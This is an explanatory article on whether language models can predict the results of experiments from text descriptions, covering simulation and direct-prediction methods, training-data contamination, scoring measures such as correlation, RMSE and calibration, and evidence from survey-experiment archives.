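# Can language models predict the results of experiments from a text description, and what does their accuracy rest on?

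## What does it mean to predict an experiment from its description?

Predicting an experiment from its description means stating its result after reading what the researchers did but not what they found. Scientists do this informally when they decide which study to run. Since about 2023, researchers have also asked large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do it. They give a model the description, ask for the result, and compare its answer with the actual result. In a prominent test, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) compared predictions by OpenAI's GPT-4 with the results of 70 experiments involving 119,330 participants in the United States. The predictions correlated strongly with the measured effects.

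A strong correlation between a model's predictions and the actual results can have several causes. The published results may have been in the model's training data. The model may instead have used general regularities in how people react to messages, hints in the wording of the description, or something closer to reasoning about the case. The cause matters a good deal to anyone who wants to forecast a study that nobody has run yet.

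### An invented experiment

Suppose a research team wants to know whether people support a tax more when they hear what the money is for. The team recruits 2,000 adults for an online questionnaire and randomly assigns each to read one of two messages. The short message announces a tax of 20 cents per litre on sugary drinks. The long message has the same text plus one sentence promising that all the money will pay for school meals. Everyone then rates their support for the tax from 0 (none) to 100 (complete).

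The people who read the short message are the control group. The added sentence is the treatment, and the rating is the outcome measure. If support averages 46 in the control group and 51 among those who read the long message, the treatment effect is the difference, 5 points. This is a survey experiment because everything happens inside a questionnaire. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) also lists short videos and games as treatments, after which researchers compare participants' attitudes or behaviour with those of a control group.

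Because people were assigned a message at random, the 5-point difference can be attributed to the added sentence. If they had picked their own message, parents might have picked the one about school meals, and the difference would then partly reflect who read each message. Even with random assignment, the two groups differ slightly by chance, so the observed effect is an estimate. A second run with 2,000 new people might give 4 points or 6.

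### Language models and the training cutoff

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a passage and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it by having it predict the next token throughout an enormous body of writing and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve the predictions. A trained model can write by picking one token after another according to these probabilities. It can also calculate the probability of a passage someone else wrote by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

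The training text includes journal articles and news reports, so it may include the experiment a researcher asks about. The training cutoff is the date after which no text was added. If the tax team published in 2022 and the model's cutoff falls in 2023, a correct prediction could be recall. If the team released nothing until after the cutoff, the result cannot be in the training data, though older studies of taxes and their purposes may well be. Luke Hewitt, one of the researchers behind the GPT-4 test, told Miller that newer models are harder to vet because their training data include more recent text and because some of them search the web. Evaluators may therefore need an archive of studies that have never been online.

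### Three ways of getting a prediction

In participant simulation, the researcher has the model answer as a respondent would. For the tax experiment, the prompt might describe a 54-year-old woman in Ohio who votes Democratic, present the short message, and ask for her rating. The researcher does this for many profiles that together resemble the real sample, then repeats the process with the long message. If the simulated ratings average 55 after the short message and 63 after the long one, the predicted treatment effect is 8 points. The researcher never asks the model what effect the added sentence has. Ashokkumar and colleagues obtained their predictions this way.

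When the answer is a choice from a fixed list, such as "support" or "oppose", researchers can calculate the distribution of answers without running the simulation many times. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) divided the probability the model gave each permitted answer by the total for all of them. The resulting shares are those that infinitely many simulated runs with the same prompt would produce. If the total falls well below 1, the model is putting much of its probability on text that is not a permitted answer, and the prompt needs rewriting. Aher and colleagues advised tuning prompts on this total alone, before looking at any outcome, so that nobody adjusts the wording until the hoped-for finding appears.

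In direct prediction, the researcher describes both conditions to the model and asks for the result, such as which message wins more support or by how many points, instead of asking it to imitate respondents. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same task as 119 human experts, which was to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Direct prediction can also be used in sciences that don't study people. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 multiple-choice, free-text and numerical questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. A free-text answer is correct if it meets criteria written by experts, and a numerical answer is correct if it falls in an accepted range. For the tax experiment,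 that range might be 3 to 7 points.

Simulating an experiment with a language model and asking the same model outright for the result can give different answers. Manning, Zhu and Horton found this in *Automated Social Science* when they simulated a negotiation, a bail hearing, a job interview and an auction. Their comparison included no human data, so it doesn't show which answers were more accurate. But it does show that "the model's prediction" is ambiguous unless we know how the researcher got it.

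The remaining method asks no question at all. The researcher takes a report of the finished study, makes a copy with the result changed, and checks which version the model finds more probable. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test of this kind, BrainBench, from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For the tax experiment, one abstract would report that the promise of school meals raised support and the other that it lowered support. The measure is perplexity, which for a passage of t tokens is

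PPL = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens) ).

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. A model that gave every token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. The version of the abstract with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice, and the difference in perplexity is used as a measure of the model's confidence. Because the two versions share nearly all their words, the difference comes from the changed words and from how well the rest of the text fits with them.

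This last method needs the token probabilities, which companies often do not provide for their commercial models. It also gives less information, because choosing between "raised" and "lowered" predicts the direction of an effect but not its size. Random guessing would be right half the time. The abstracts also reveal that there was a difference worth reporting and which quantity it concerned. A simulation of the tax experiment is not given this information and can produce an effect of zero.

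### What the description may contain

A fair description of the tax experiment would give both messages word for word, the question with both ends of its scale, and the make-up of the sample. It would leave out the averages and any title that reveals the result, such as "Naming a tax's purpose wins support". Descriptions of experiments outside the social sciences contain equivalent information. For each question, Sehwag and colleagues specified the system under study, the conditions, the interventions and the measurements. They put background knowledge from earlier papers in a separate block so that they could test models with and without it. They included only studies published after 31 March 2025, which was later than the cutoffs of the models they tested, and excluded simulations and purely theoretical work.

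It is hard to describe an experiment precisely enough for an informed forecast without giving the answer away. The 405 questions took 7,380 hours of expert time and cost $336,000. Among other things, reviewers had to check that the wrong options in the multiple-choice questions were scientifically plausible, since a model can otherwise find the right option by ruling out the implausible ones.

Altered abstracts are even harder to get right, because other parts of the text depend on the result. Luo and colleagues used 200 test cases written by human experts and 100 written by GPT-4, and their instructions to GPT-4 illustrate the problems. If an edit turns "increases" into "decreases", a later sentence that begins "This increase" reveals the change. So does the wrong article, if "a decline" becomes "a enhancement". The conclusion has to change along with the finding. The altered result must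 also be false, not just unreported. If a brain-imaging abstract mentions only activity in the hippocampus, the striatum may have been active too, so an altered version that reports activity there could be true.

Any such editing leaves some hints about the results. The opening sentences of an abstract stay unchanged, and the researchers wrote them after they had the results. A stated hypothesis is a borderline case. Although it isn't a result, a model could do well by repeating it, because researchers tend to hypothesise effects they have reason to expect.

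### From human forecasts to simulated participants

People were forecasting experiments systematically well before language models could. The economist Robin Hanson proposed betting markets on scientific questions in "Could gambling save science?", and others later tried the idea on replications, which are repeat runs of published studies. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays out if the finding holds up, and its price is read as the probability that it will. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, a study of such markets in a US defence research programme, reports pooled results from four earlier projects, in which the markets were right about 76 of 104 replications and a simple survey of researchers' beliefs was right about 68 of 103. In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) concluded from such data that the scientific community has information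 about which findings will replicate.

DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, called for researchers to routinely collect forecasts of new results. They expected benefits including better experimental designs and less bias against null results (findings of no effect). They put this into practice with the Social Science Prediction Platform, where a research team posts a survey of 5 to 15 minutes about its study, forecasters fill it in, and the team later compares their answers with the data (Behavioral Scientist, *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*). DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, examined 100 projects and found that forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but that the average forecast was quite predictive of the actual effect. GPT-4's predictions in the 2026 test were also quite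 predictive of the actual effects but overestimated them on average.

Language models entered this research as stand-ins for the participants, not the forecasters. Aher and colleagues coined the term "Turing Experiment" for a simulation of a whole sample of people in a study. They varied the participants by surname and title. One prompt, for example, described Ms. Olson reading a sentence and left the model to complete her judgment of its grammar. They ran four classic studies: a bargaining game about fairness, a test of sentences that mislead the reader, Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience, in which participants believe they are giving electric shocks, and the "wisdom of crowds", in which many people estimate a quantity. The largest model reproduced the known finding in the first three. In the fourth, several recent models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, answered too accurately to match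 human participants. Most simulated participants gave the exact melting point of aluminium, 660 degrees Celsius, which few real people could do.

Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, compared the simulated person to *homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory, and named it *homo silicus*. In one of his experiments, a participant divides money between two people. In one scenario, 31% of real participants chose an equal division and 68% chose an unequal one with a larger total. GPT-3 did not show this variation by itself. It chose the larger total unless it was instructed to care about equality or its own gain, and only the most capable version responded to those instructions. Horton saw the main use as cheap pilot studies, with the results then confirmed with real people. All his experiments together cost about $50.

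Both works considered early on whether the model might be recalling results. Aher and colleagues required that the training data contain no prior data specific to the experiment, since the model might otherwise repeat them. They admitted that this is hard to enforce on a model that someone else has trained, so they wrote new material for three of their four studies, including a new obedience scenario. Horton recommended avoiding textbook phrasing. He also asked GPT-3 what share of people had chosen one of the options in four of the original scenarios. It answered 59, 57, 43 and 16%, while the true figures were 31, 78, 100 and 52%. These errors are decent evidence that the model could not recite the numbers, but much weaker evidence that the general lesson of such a famous experiment had not influenced it.

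Both works checked whether a known finding would reappear, so neither was strictly a forecast. They also covered only a handful of experiments. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a limitation of the early simulations in general.

### Predicting an effect and predicting an answer

Other researchers were meanwhile using simulated respondents to reproduce opinion polls. Success with polls doesn't show that a model can predict experiments, and Aher and colleagues suspected that polls are the easier task. Internet text contains many links between party, religion and voting, for example, whereas what people do in an experiment sometimes contradicts what they say when asked.

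In the tax experiment, support averaged 46 without the added sentence and 51 with it. A model that predicts 60 and 65 is off by 14 points on both averages but exactly right about the effect. A model that predicts 49 and 48 is off by only 3 points on each, which would be respectable for a poll, but it wrongly predicts that the added sentence lowers support. The effect is the difference between the two averages, so an error that is the same in both cancels out, while even small errors can reverse the predicted effect if they differ.

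For the same reason, a good forecast of the effect doesn't justify reporting the simulated averages as public opinion. Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, discusses a similar case in a commentary on the 2026 test, in which a politician wonders what voters would think of a new tax. A model can quickly produce a plausible figure, but it derives that figure from patterns in its training data and the design of the prompt, whereas a survey records what particular people answered at a particular time. Horton had noted that in much of social science, the direction of causal effects matters more than exact levels. The 60 and 65 would be adequate for that purpose but badly misleading for setting the tax.

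## How are predictions scored against observed results?

A single prediction is hard to judge. If a model predicts an effect of 8 points for the tax experiment and the observed effect is 5, the prediction has the right sign but is 3 points too high. Whether that is a good prediction depends on how much such effects vary and how close a simple guess would have come. Researchers therefore compare predictions for many effects, p, with the observed effects, o.

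Comparing effects across studies requires a common scale, since one study may measure ratings from 0 to 100 and another the dollars people donate. Researchers often divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of its outcome, which measures how much individuals differ. If ratings of the tax have an SD of 25 points, an effect of 5 points is 0.2 SD. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had several models forecast effects from researchers' registered study plans. She asked for most forecasts in the original units, such as percentage points, and converted them afterwards. Her main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

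### Correlation and the size of errors

The correlation between predicted and observed effects is

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(oᵢ − ō) / √[ Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² · Σ(oᵢ − ō)² ],

where p̄ and ō are the two averages. It is high when the model predicts larger effects for the treatments that had larger effects. The root mean squared error measures the typical distance between prediction and result:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) · Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)² ].

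Suppose five treatments have observed effects of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, and a model predicts 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. Every prediction is exactly twice the result, so the correlation (r) is 1, the highest possible value. The errors are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points. Their squares average 44, so the root-mean-square error (RMSE) is 6.6 points. Someone who knew nothing about the treatments and answered 6 every time would have an RMSE of 2.8.

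| Forecast | r | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 1 | 6.6 |
| The same, halved | 1 | 0 |
| Always 6 | undefined | 2.8 |
| Always 0 | undefined | 6.6 |

By RMSE, the model does no better than a forecast of zero effect for every message. But it ranks the messages perfectly, whereas a constant forecast cannot rank them and has an undefined correlation with the results because it does not vary. The model's forecasts would therefore be more useful to a charity choosing one of the five messages, while a finance ministry that needs to know how far support will rise would be better off with the constant forecast of 6.

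Both measures fit into one equation. If s_p and s_o are the standard deviations of the predictions and the observed effects, then

RMSE² = (p̄ − ō)² + (s_p − r·s_o)² + (1 − r²)·s_o².

In the example, the three terms are 36, 8 and 0. The first is 36 because the predictions are too high on average, and the second is 8 because they are too spread out. Neither error changes the correlation, which affects only the third term. That term is zero here because the predictions match the order and relative spacing of the results exactly.

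The middle term is zero when the spread of the predictions is r times the spread of the results, so an imperfect forecaster should predict effects that vary less than real effects do. If r = 0.5 and the observed effects have an SD of 4 points, the predictions should have an SD of 2 points. A simulation whose effects vary as much as real ones may look more realistic but have a larger error. DellaVigna and Vivalt also include shrinkage in their method for combining human forecasts.

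A related problem arises when language models mark essays. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a reanalysis that used eight language models, in place of human markers, to score pupils' essays from a school trial. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores, at 0.73, still produced a rather modest estimate of the treatment effect. This model was measuring an outcome rather than forecasting one, but again a good correlation across essays did little to protect against an error in the difference between two groups.

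A few bad misses can dominate RMSE because it squares the errors. For GPT-6 Astra, the newest model Vivalt tested, the median absolute error was 0.053 SD and the mean absolute error was 0.098 SD, while the mean squared error on the same forecasts was 0.021, which corresponds to an RMSE of about 0.15 SD. The median is the error on a typical question, whereas the RMSE mostly reflects a handful of papers that the model forecast badly.

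None of these figures shows whether a model tends to guess too high or too low. For that, researchers use the signed error, the average of p − o. But one prediction 5 points too high and another 5 points too low average to zero, so the signed error doesn't show how large the errors are. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, therefore used absolute errors for their main comparisons and signed errors to separate overestimates from underestimates.

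### Rescaling the predictions

Halving the five predictions removes the whole error and leaves the correlation at 1, but only someone who has seen the five results would know to halve them. This limits rescaling as a remedy for the overestimates that Ashokkumar and colleagues found in GPT-4's predictions.

The factor that minimises the error is k = Σpᵢoᵢ / Σpᵢ², which here is 440/880 = 0.5. If an evaluator calculates k from the same results used for the test, the rescaled predictions can never have a larger error than "always 0", because k could be set to 0. This is true even if the predictions are random numbers. If the model got every sign wrong, k would be negative and rescaling would correct them all.

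The factor must therefore come from other experiments. If the model's predictions in earlier studies needed multiplying by 0.6, applying that factor to the five treatments would reduce the RMSE from 6.6 to 1.3. If the earlier studies had suggested 0.25, the RMSE would be 3.3, which is worse than always answering 6. Rescaling works to the extent that the model exaggerates by a similar amount in both sets of experiments. When the real effects are unknown, Li and Ji recommend calibrating against experiments with similar scenarios or similar reasons for expecting an effect. Researchers still have to judge how similar the experiments need to be.

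The slope of a line fitted through the results plotted against the forecasts shows how much the forecasts need rescaling. A slope of 0.5 means that when one forecast is 10 points higher than another, the result is on average 5 points higher. Vivalt found slopes between 0.86 and 0.90 for the three newest models in her study, so their forecasts needed little rescaling.

### Chance in the observed effects

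Because observed effects contain sampling error, even a forecaster who knew every true effect would not correlate perfectly with them. The adjusted correlation allows for this:

r_adj = r / √R.

R is the reliability of the observed effects, the share of their variance that reflects real differences between treatments. A simple estimate is

R = 1 − (average SE²) / (variance of the observed effects),

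where SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The reasoning is that chance errors widen the spread of the observed effects but have nothing to do with the predictions. They enlarge the bottom of the fraction that defines r and, on average, leave the top as it was.

If the observed effects have a variance of 25 and a standard error of 3, their reliability R is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. Dividing a raw correlation of 0.60 by the square root of R, 0.8, gives an adjusted correlation of 0.75. If the evaluator had put the standard error at 4, R would be 0.36 and the adjusted correlation would be 1.0. The adjusted correlation estimates how well the predictions would match the true effects, and it can be badly inflated if the reliability estimate is too low. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares correlations between questionnaire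 scales in people and in models, reports this kind of over-correction and caps corrected values at 1. It corrects only for noise in the human data. The same choice is sensible for forecasts, because noise in a forecast makes it less accurate for whoever uses it.

The adjustment overstates accuracy in two situations. The first is when a model recalls a published estimate. The formula assumes that predictions are unrelated to the chance errors in the results, but a recalled estimate includes its chance error. The second is a megastudy, a large experiment that tests many treatments on the same outcome, usually with a single control group. If that group happens to score low, every treatment looks better by the same amount, which doesn't change the differences between treatments. Subtracting the full squared standard errors then removes too much, making R too low and the adjusted correlation too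 high.

There is an equivalent correction for the size of errors. Vivalt calculated

adjusted MSE = Σ wᵢ·[ (pᵢ − oᵢ)² − SEᵢ² ],

where MSE is the mean squared error, the square of the RMSE, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. A perfect forecast of the true effects would score about zero. On the questions for which she had standard errors, this lowered GPT-6 Astra's figure from 0.0236 to 0.0145. Nearly two fifths of the apparent error was chance in the studies, which no forecaster could have predicted.

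### Pooling effects from several studies

Correlations across a large archive of studies combine success at predicting which studies have large effects with success at predicting which treatment works best within a study.

| | Observed effects | Predicted effects | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 2 | 0 |
| Study B | 11, 12, 13 | 12, 11, 12 | 0 |
| Both pooled | all six | all six | 0.98 |

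The predictions don't help choose a treatment within either study. In study A, for example, the model gives the weakest and strongest treatments the same score. Pooling all six effects gives a correlation of 0.98 because the model correctly predicts that every treatment in study B has a much larger effect than any in study A. This may reflect real knowledge that could help someone decide which line of research to fund, but the difference may also have been easy to predict if study A tested single sentences and study B tested hour-long courses.

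To measure how well a model ranks treatments within a study, an evaluator can calculate r in each study and average the values, or subtract the study's average prediction from each prediction and its average result from each result before pooling. Each study needs enough treatments, since with only three, r can be high by luck. A model may also rank the treatments correctly in every study but misjudge the general level of each study, which makes the pooled correlation low if the averages are not subtracted.

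When pooling studies, the evaluator also has to decide which direction of each outcome counts as positive, since one study may ask about support for a policy and another about opposition to it. Suppose three studies have effects of 4, 5 and 6 and the model predicts 6, 5 and 4. The correlation is −1. If the middle study had coded its outcome the other way round, its effect and its prediction would both be −5, and the correlation would be 0.94, even though the model's knowledge is the same. When every effect is coded as positive, r depends only on relative size, but with mixed coding, predicting the signs correctly also raises r. RMSE is the same in both cases, so it is worth reporting alongside the correlation.

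Studies with many outcomes can dominate a pooled score. Vivalt averaged the squared errors within each paper and then gave every paper equal weight. Weighting every question equally instead lowers GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error from 0.021 to 0.016. Either choice is defensible, but scores that use different weights are not comparable.

### Direction and null results

Directional accuracy is the share of effects whose sign the model predicts correctly:

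DA = (number of effects where p and o have the same sign) / n.

Scoring predictions by direction alone suits decisions that depend only on whether a treatment helps or harms. Predicted effects of 0.1 points and 50 points both count as correct if the observed effect is positive.

Many evaluators calculate directional accuracy only for statistically significant effects, those too large to be plausibly due to chance if the true effect were zero. When a true effect is close to zero, the sign of the observed effect is nearly random, so it would be unfair to mark a forecaster down for getting it wrong. But this rule also removes null results from the test. Imagine 100 treatments, of which 54 significantly raise an outcome, 6 significantly lower it and 40 have no detectable effect. A model that predicts an increase every time is right about 54 of the 60 significant effects, a directional accuracy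 of 90%. It has also predicted 40 increases that the researchers did not find, but its score would be the same if it had correctly predicted no effect for those 40.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Cui and colleagues on 156 published studies. Language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model, but they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people. A model that does this would be little help in deciding which treatments to drop.

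Selecting only significant effects also inflates their average measured size, because an effect is more likely to pass the threshold when chance has made it look larger. A model that overestimates effects will therefore look more accurate than it is. A better report gives the directional accuracy on significant effects together with the share of null results for which the model predicted a sizeable effect. "Sizeable" should mean a fixed number of points rather than statistical significance, because a researcher can make almost any simulated difference significant by simulating enough respondents. Null results among people can also be misleading, since a small study can miss a real effect.

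### Choices and tolerance ranges

When a model picks one answer from a list, the score is the share of correct picks. How good a score is depends on the number of options, because guessing gets half of two-option questions right but only a quarter of four-option questions. The formula (accuracy − c)/(1 − c), where c is the share that guessing would get right, adjusts for this by giving 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 with two options and 0.47 with four.

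Luck also affects scores on small tests. On the 300 pairs of abstracts that Luo and colleagues assembled, random guessing would score between about 44% and 56% in 19 tests out of 20.

For numerical answers, Sehwag and colleagues had experts set lower and upper limits, accounting for measurement precision and experimental variability. The score is the share of predictions that fall at or between these limits. If the range is 3 to 7 points, predictions of 7.1 and 70 both count as equally wrong.

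The width of the range that counts as correct can determine which forecaster scores higher. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), a language model and human analysts reanalysed the data of 82 published studies rather than forecasting their results. With a tolerance of 0.05 SD, the model matched the original effect in 40% of studies and the humans in 28%. With a tolerance of 0.20 SD, the same analyses gave 65% for the model and 66% for the humans. At that wider tolerance, a forecaster who always answers 0.2 SD would be right about every effect between 0 and 0.4 SD.

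Scores that combine several question formats need particular care because guessing can earn points in some of them. In Sehwag and colleagues' question set, 40% of the questions are multiple-choice with three or four options. A forecaster who guessed at those and got everything else wrong would score between 10% and 13% overall. Gemini 3 Pro marked the free-text answers, and the accuracy scores did not differ significantly when the researchers repeated the marking with GPT-5.2.

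### Calibration

A forecaster who is right 60% of the time is much more useful if we know which 60%. Calibration is the agreement between how sure a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. To check it, researchers sort predictions into groups by stated probability, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compare each group with how often the predicted event happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) plots this comparison for three language models and for the users of the forecasting site Metaculus. A common summary is the expected calibration error,

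ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where b stands for a group, n_b for the number of predictions in it, and the other two terms for its share of correct answers and its average stated probability. If a model says 90% on 50 questions and gets 35 right, that group is off by 20 percentage points.

A forecaster who picks at random on every two-option question and states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the experiments. Useful probabilities must also separate likely successes from likely failures. Sehwag and colleagues asked for confidence ratings from 1 to 5 instead of probabilities. A rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage, so these ratings can only show whether accuracy rises with confidence. Among the human forecasters DellaVigna and Vivalt studied, greater confidence went with lower accuracy.

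A forecaster can predict the size of an effect as a range. Vivalt asked six models for the 10th and 90th percentiles, so 80% of observed results should fall between them. For five of the models, between 74.7% and 82.9% did, but for GPT-5.1 only 65.3% did, so its ranges were too narrow. She had told the models to allow for sampling error as well as uncertainty about the effect itself. Without that instruction, even a model with a good idea of the true effect would give ranges that miss too many observed results. The overall percentage can also look right when very wide ranges on some questions offset very narrow ones on others, so she checked whether wider ranges went with larger errors, and they generally did.

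### Simple baselines

A score means little until we know what a forecaster with almost no information would get. For errors in effect size, the obvious baseline is to predict zero for every treatment, and one that is harder to beat is to predict the average effect. In the example with five treatments, "always 6" had an unfair advantage because 6 is the average of the results to be predicted. Vivalt avoided this by predicting each paper's effects from the average of the other papers in her sample. Even this average uses results that a real forecaster might not have had yet, so it is a slightly demanding baseline.

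The improvement over a baseline is

skill = 1 − MSE(model) / MSE(baseline),

which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the baseline and negative for worse ones. It can change the picture completely. On the papers released from January 2026 onwards, GPT-5.5 had a mean squared error of 0.032. On the subset released from May onwards it had 0.023, which looks like better forecasting. But the effects in the later papers were also smaller, and the error from always predicting zero fell from 0.086 to 0.040. GPT-5.5 removed 62% of the baseline error in the full set and only 42% in the later papers. For the same reason, a fair comparison of an old and a new model needs the same questions for both.

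When earlier data exist, the baseline can be the average result of previous studies of the same treatment and outcome, or an ordinary statistical regression trained on people's responses. Li and Ji trained such regressions, whose errors in treatment effects were about half those of the language models. These comparisons show whether a language model is worth using when other evidence is available, whereas beating a baseline of zero shows only that the model has some information.

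Directional accuracy needs a baseline well above 50%, because researchers mostly test treatments they expect to work. When Vivalt coded every outcome so that an increase was desirable, relatively few of the effects were negative, so predicting an improvement every time would often have been correct. A stricter baseline is how often the researchers' own hypotheses gave the right sign. If they did so for 85% of the significant effects and a model also scores 85%, the model may only have inferred what the researchers expected to find.

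## How well do models predict survey experiments?

Much of the evidence on survey experiments comes from an archive of 70 that Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled. All 70 used nationally representative samples of Americans, and the original researchers preregistered every one, recording their plans before collecting data. Preregistration makes it harder to drop a disappointing result without anyone noticing, so the archive should contain more small and null effects than a set of journal articles would.

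The average experiment in the archive had about 1,700 participants and contributed between six and seven effects. With 1,700 people split equally into two groups, the standard error of an effect is about 0.05 SD. With five groups, it is about 0.08 SD. Many messages in a questionnaire move opinion by only 0.1 or 0.2 SD, so chance accounts for a fair part of the measured effects that the model has to predict.

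### From a profile to a predicted effect

The researchers refined participant simulation by averaging the simulated answers over many prompt wordings as well as many demographic profiles, and by choosing at random which condition to treat as the control.

Averaging over many wordings reduces errors that subtracting one condition's average from another's does not remove. In the tax experiment, for example, a wording that draws attention to the school meals would change the predicted effect. If such distortions vary randomly between wordings and are typically 4 points, averaging over 16 wordings reduces them to about 1 point. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the wordings share, such as overestimating how much people care about school meals.

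Many survey experiments have no natural control group, and the choice of control changes the effects. Suppose the tax experiment had a third message, which promised the money for roads, and average support was 46 for the short message, 51 for school meals and 49 for roads. With the short message as the control, the effects are +5 for school meals and +3 for roads. With the school-meals message as the control, they are −5 for the short message and −2 for roads. Ashokkumar and colleagues repeated the random choice of control many times, so their result does not depend on one arbitrary choice.

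Choosing the control condition at random also makes about half the effects negative, so a forecaster gains nothing by always predicting a positive effect. But a forecaster can still get credit by identifying which condition contains the persuasive message and expecting it to work. Some of GPT-4's success may come from these fairly easy predictions.

### How strong the correlation is

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and observed effects in the 2024 version of their study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which covered 476 effects and 105,165 participants. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation is again strong, about as high as for the pooled forecasts of human volunteers, and it stays high for studies that were not public by GPT-4's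 training cutoff.

A correlation of 0.85 means that a straight line fitted to the predictions accounts for 72% of the variance in the observed effects (0.85 squared). It also gives a rough idea of how often the direction is right. If predictions and results both follow a normal distribution around zero, the share with matching signs is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

which is 82% for r = 0.85. Directional accuracy on the statistically significant effects would be higher, since the errors would mostly concern effects near zero.

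The 0.85 correlation pools effects from the whole archive, so part of it may reflect differences between experiments rather than between treatments in the same experiment. The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies, and the correlations were lower.

Correlations were also high for prominent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so the result is unlikely to depend on some peculiarity of GPT-4. Open-weight models also make studies easier to repeat, because a downloaded model stays the same. Bickley points out that companies change or retire their commercial models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a study that used one.

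### Effects about twice too large

According to Bickley, GPT-4 overestimates the effects by a factor of around two, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use its predictions without correcting them.

Recall that the best multiplier for a set of predictions is k = Σpᵢoᵢ / Σpᵢ². Substituting it into the sum of squared errors gives

Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)² = Σoᵢ² + (1 − 2k)·Σpᵢ².

If the best multiplier is one half, the last term is zero and the error equals Σoᵢ², the same as if every prediction were zero. So a forecaster's predictions can correlate at 0.85 with the results and still, before rescaling, have the same RMSE as always predicting zero. "Twice too large" might instead mean that the predictions are spread twice as widely as the results. The best multiplier is then about 0.43, and the unscaled RMSE is 26% larger than that of always predicting zero.

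Multiplying the predictions by the right constant, k, would correct their scale. Choosing the control condition at random makes the effects average around zero, so the RMSE of the rescaled predictions is √(1 − r²) times the RMSE of predicting zero for every effect. For r = 0.85, this factor is 0.53, so their error would be almost 50% lower than that of predicting zero. The archive can provide k only for studies similar to those in it.

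The overestimate can lead researchers to recruit too few people for an experiment. Bickley expects model forecasts to supplement the small pilot studies that researchers run to judge whether an effect is large enough to justify a full experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD at the usual significance level, a team needs about 390 people in each of two groups. If the true effect is 0.1 SD, the team needs nearly 1,570 per group, and with 390 it would have only about a 29% chance of detecting the effect. A team that relied on the unscaled prediction would probably miss the effect and might well abandon a treatment that works.

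The overestimate matters much less to someone who only needs to choose between messages, including harmful ones. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. According to Bickley, the model may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages but still help someone pick the most effective ones from an existing set.

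### Effects that people did not show

Analyses of the 70-experiment archive test whether larger predicted effects go with larger actual effects. Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) instead tested whether simulations of 156 published studies agreed with the original experiments on whether there was an effect. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), which reuses their data, describes the studies as scenario-based experiments from psychology and management, in which participants read about a situation and respond to it. For example, they might read about a manager who takes credit for a colleague's idea and then rate how fair the manager is. The data include the experimental materials, the published summary statistics for people and the models' archived responses. One study has six conditions and 11 effects, and another four conditions and two effects.

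In that test, simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the human nulls. A significant result from a model with both rates would be almost no evidence that a hypothesis is true. If half of 200 hypotheses were true, the model would report a significant effect for 81 of the true ones and 83 of the false ones. A hypothesis that passed the simulation would then have a 49% chance of being true, compared with 50% before the simulation.

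This calculation is a little unfair because each figure is the highest for any model, and the figures may come from different models. Even so, a significant simulated effect is very weak evidence that people would show one.

Too little variation among simulated respondents could produce many of these false effects. Suppose two messages differ by 2 points, with 100 people reading each. If individual ratings have an SD of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 points, and the difference is not statistically significant. If simulated ratings have an SD of only 5 points, the standard error is 0.7, and the same difference is highly significant. The predicted effect is equally small in both cases, so its correlation with real effects would be the same, but only the second would pass a significance test. That helps explain how models can do well on the archive and badly on null results.

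### Foreign-policy decisions, alone and in groups

Survey experiments normally record what people decide alone. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also simulated people who talk to each other before deciding. They used three foreign policy experiments from Kertzer and colleagues (2022), each about a known bias in judgment.

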